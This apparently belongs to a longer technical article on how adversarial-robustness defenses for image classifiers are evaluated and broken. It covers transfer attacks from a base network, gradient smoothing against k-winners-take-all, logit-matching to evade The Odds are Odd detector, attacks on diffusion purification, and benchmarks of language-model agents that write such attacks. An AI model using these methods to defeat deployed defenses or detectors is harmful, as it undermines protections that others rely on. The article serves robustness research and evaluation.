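RobustBench's figure of 64.20% combines AutoAttack with images made by running APGD on the base network, without the differential-equation block. This transfer attack fooled the defended network on about 700 test images that AutoAttack had failed to break.

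Transfer attacks are often weak, as they were on k-winners-take-all. But Tramèr and colleagues point out that they can be strong when the attacker has a nearly identical model that is easier to attack. They note that BPDA can be seen as a transfer attack, since replacing one layer's derivative amounts to using the gradient of a similar, smoother network.

An attacker could hardly find a closer match to the defended network than its base network. In the TRADES experiment, Kang and colleagues kept all of the base network's weights except the last layer's. A change that moves the features well into another class's region on the base network will often move them toward another equilibrium on the defended one. The block then removes any remaining trace of the original class, completing the misclassification.

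Kang and colleagues had seen some of this. At a budget of 0.1, a CIFAR-10 network was 55.59% accurate under direct PGD but 34% accurate on adversarial images transferred from a network without the block. They suggested that gradient masking might be the reason, but still presented the block as a source of robustness.

### k-winners-take-all, attacked by hand

The k-winners-take-all defense was trained with its discontinuous activation functions in place, so there is no base network without them for an attacker to use. RobustBench's 7.40% robust accuracy for this defense comes from one run of APGD on the cross-entropy loss and thirty restarts of Square Attack.

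Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack to work despite jumps in the network's output, which make the output resemble a staircase. If each step is 0.001 wide and 0.001 high, the slope is zero almost everywhere, but comparing the heights of two points 0.03 apart gives a slope of about 1, which is the overall slope the attack needs.

They therefore estimated the gradient from 20,000 random changes to the image, each typically as large as the attacker's full budget. The differences between jumps mostly averaged out, leaving the overall slope. After 100 PGD steps along this smoothed gradient, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16% on an adversarially trained network, and from 13.1% to zero on one without adversarial training.

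The attack takes about two million evaluations per image, some 200 times as many as a full AutoAttack run. It also targeted a different network from the one on the leaderboard, so its 0.16% can't simply replace the leaderboard's 7.40%, but the result suggests that 7.40% is still too high.

### A detector that the usual attacks trigger

Another of Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen cases shows a different limit. A defense called *The Odds are Odd* doesn't try to classify adversarial examples correctly. It tries to recognize and reject them, by checking how the logits change when it adds random noise δ to the image. For the predicted class $y$ and each other class $i$, it computes

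$$\bar\Delta_i(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[z_i(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\right]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}_{s_2}$$

and rejects the image if the result is above a threshold for any class. The part $s_2$ is the predicted class's lead without noise, and $s_1$ is minus its average lead with noise. The sum is therefore the part of the lead that noise destroys.

Suppose the threshold is 2. Some typical images might give:

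| Image | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | −4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | accepted |
| Altered by PGD | −10.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | rejected |
| Altered just enough to change the class | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 | rejected |
| Altered to imitate an unaltered image | −4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | accepted |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed, so it produces suspiciously confident predictions. An attack that minimizes the change to the input stops at the decision boundary, where noise easily restores the original class. The defense detects both kinds of attack, and its developers reported a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

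Tramèr and colleagues aimed between these extremes. For each image, they picked an unaltered image $x_t$ of another class and used PGD to minimize

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

so that the altered image $x'$ had the logits of an ordinary picture. It fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images with one kind of noise and 10% with ten. When they also averaged the objective over random noise, the detector caught none, fewer than it would reject among unaltered images.

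The defense's developers had already tried averaging over noise, but with the usual PGD objective, which still pushed the confidence too high. AutoAttack would have had the same trouble, because it searches for any misclassified image and cannot account for a separate detector.

### Defenses that change the image first

Some defenses process the image before classifying it, often with a random component. Mixup Inference blends the image with several random others and averages the network's predictions on the blends. Its strongest version, which includes adversarial training, had a reported accuracy of 57%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 43.9% by averaging gradients over many random blends at each PGD step. The same network had 42.5% accuracy without the blending, so the blending added little or nothing. They also reduced the accuracy of ME-Net, another such defense, to 15%, compared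 with 18.2% under AutoAttack.

Other defenses solve an optimization problem for each image at test time, for example to adjust the image or the network before predicting. Attackers then have to account for how their changes to the image affect the solution, which may mean computing a gradient through every iteration. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that Croce and others broke nine adaptive test-time defenses in a single 2022 paper.

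Diffusion purification combines several of these difficulties. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise. The defense adds noise to the incoming image to try to mask the attacker's changes, then has the diffusion model remove it over many small steps. An ordinary classifier labels the cleaned image. The attacker has to follow the gradient back through every denoising step, and random noise changes the result on each run.

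According to *AUTO-ART*, a survey of robustness testing (Talluri, 2026), earlier evaluations of diffusion-based purification defenses missed adversarial examples because their gradients through the diffusion steps were inaccurate and because they judged each image by a single purification. When Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly in 2025, the defenses' apparent robustness collapsed. Another team reached the same conclusion with its testing framework, DiffHammer.

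Testing each altered image only once can overstate robustness. Suppose an image fools the defense in 5% of purifications. A single test will usually count it as a failed attack, but an attacker who can submit it 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. One fix is to purify the image many times and take a majority vote, so that occasional errors rarely change the result. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues broke these versions too. To do that, an attack has to make the wrong answer the most common one, so unlucky draws for the attacker weren't the only reason these defenses had seemed robust.

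### Entry rules and warnings

RobustBench's entry rules exclude many of these defenses. Models must have usable gradients, which rules out networks that, for instance, round their inputs to a few levels. They must also give the same output each time for a given input, which rules out Mixup Inference and diffusion purification. Optimization loops are banned too, which rules out defenses whose gradients are slow to compute and often inaccurate.

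These rules make the leaderboard's figures more comparable, but they also exclude any defense that uses randomness or optimization effectively. They still let in MeanSparse, because it makes only part of the gradient zero, and k-winners-take-all, because its gradient is nonzero, though nearly useless.

The AutoAttack software also prints a warning during a run if the model gives different outputs for the same image, if the outputs look like probabilities instead of logits, or if the gradient is exactly zero for some images. It also warns if the model appears to compute gradients while classifying, or if Square Attack noticeably lowers the accuracy remaining after the gradient attacks.

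The last of these warnings applies to k-winners-take-all, where Square Attack was by far the strongest attack. The warnings are less likely to catch MeanSparse, because its outputs are consistent, its gradients are partly usable, and Square Attack is too weak on robust CIFAR-10 networks to reveal an error of two or three points. RobustBench's column for evaluations that may be unreliable appears, in the April 2026 copy, to flag k-winners-take-all and the differential-equation network but none of the MeanSparse networks. The absence of a warning is therefore weak evidence that AutoAttack's figure is right.

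### Can software design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they studied, even though nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation. They argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated because, as an informal rule, for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. MeanSparse, published four years later, fits this rule well.

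They also compared their results with AutoAttack's on the four defenses both groups had tested. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two that they had broken completely. They noted that AutoAttack can't be applied directly to detectors and several other designs.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack, so they and their critics would both tell the developer of an unusual defense to build an adaptive attack as well. AutoAttack can also match a hand-designed attack without anyone studying the defense. Against Pang and colleagues' defense, which uses fixed class centers, Tramèr and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, and AutoAttack reduced it to zero.

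The disagreement is about how much of the expert's work a program can do. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks suggest that it could do quite a lot, because they needed only combinations of familiar techniques, such as targeted losses, BPDA and averaging over randomness. The hard part was working out which ones to use against a particular defense.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, turned that choice into a search problem. Their program tries combinations of reusable attack components on each defense and keeps what works. Across 24 defenses, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 and did about as well or slightly better on the rest. These results suggest that adaptive attacks can be at least partly automated, although the search can only combine components that people have already thought to include.

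Language-model agents are less restricted, because they can read a defense's code and write a new attack for it. Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark for this ability. It contains 51 original or third-party implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. The agent breaks a defense if it lowers the defense's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

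In the March 2025 version, the best agent on the published code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defenses. It got 31 defenses running in the required form, computed gradients for 22 of them, and made a one-step attack work on 13. One failed attempt amounted to BPDA with a useless approximation, because the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient unrelated to that step. When a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the right fix.

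The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, has higher scores:

| Attacker | Simplified defenses broken | Published defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Much of the difficulty was in programming rather than in adversarial examples. In the earlier version, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old release of TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that release didn't have. Newer models are much better at this kind of programming, so the 2025 scores probably understate what agents can do now.

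The benchmark's scoring rule is also a limitation, because an attack gets credit only if it halves a defense's accuracy. Some of the defenses may be robust enough that no attack could do this, so a score of 100% may be impossible. The rule also misses small overestimates of robustness. An agent that lowered MeanSparse's accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10% would get no credit.

### What about networks with nothing added?

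A plain PGD-trained network has no operator to replace, no random component to average out and no detector to evade. Tramèr and colleagues recommend keeping an adaptive attack as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent on a suitable loss and adding complications only when that fails, which is more or less what APGD already does for a plain network. A hand-designed attack could change little except the loss and the number of starting points, and such changes have lowered AutoAttack's figures on these networks by at most a few tenths of a point.

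Carlini and colleagues similarly included only a few of the dozens of adversarial training variants they found when choosing defenses for their benchmark, because one would attack them all in nearly the same way, despite their different training. This similarity supports AutoAttack's results, since years of attacks on one such network are evidence about the others. But it also means that if a new kind of attack broke one of these networks, it would probably break most of the leaderboard.

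Masking can occur even in networks without added components, as the unstable TRADES runs show, but AutoAttack revealed the problem there. The risk is larger when someone adds a component to a PGD-trained network and AutoAttack shows a gain of a few points. A quick first check is to attack the base network and test the resulting images on the modified one. This check alone would have erased the differential-equation block's entire gain.
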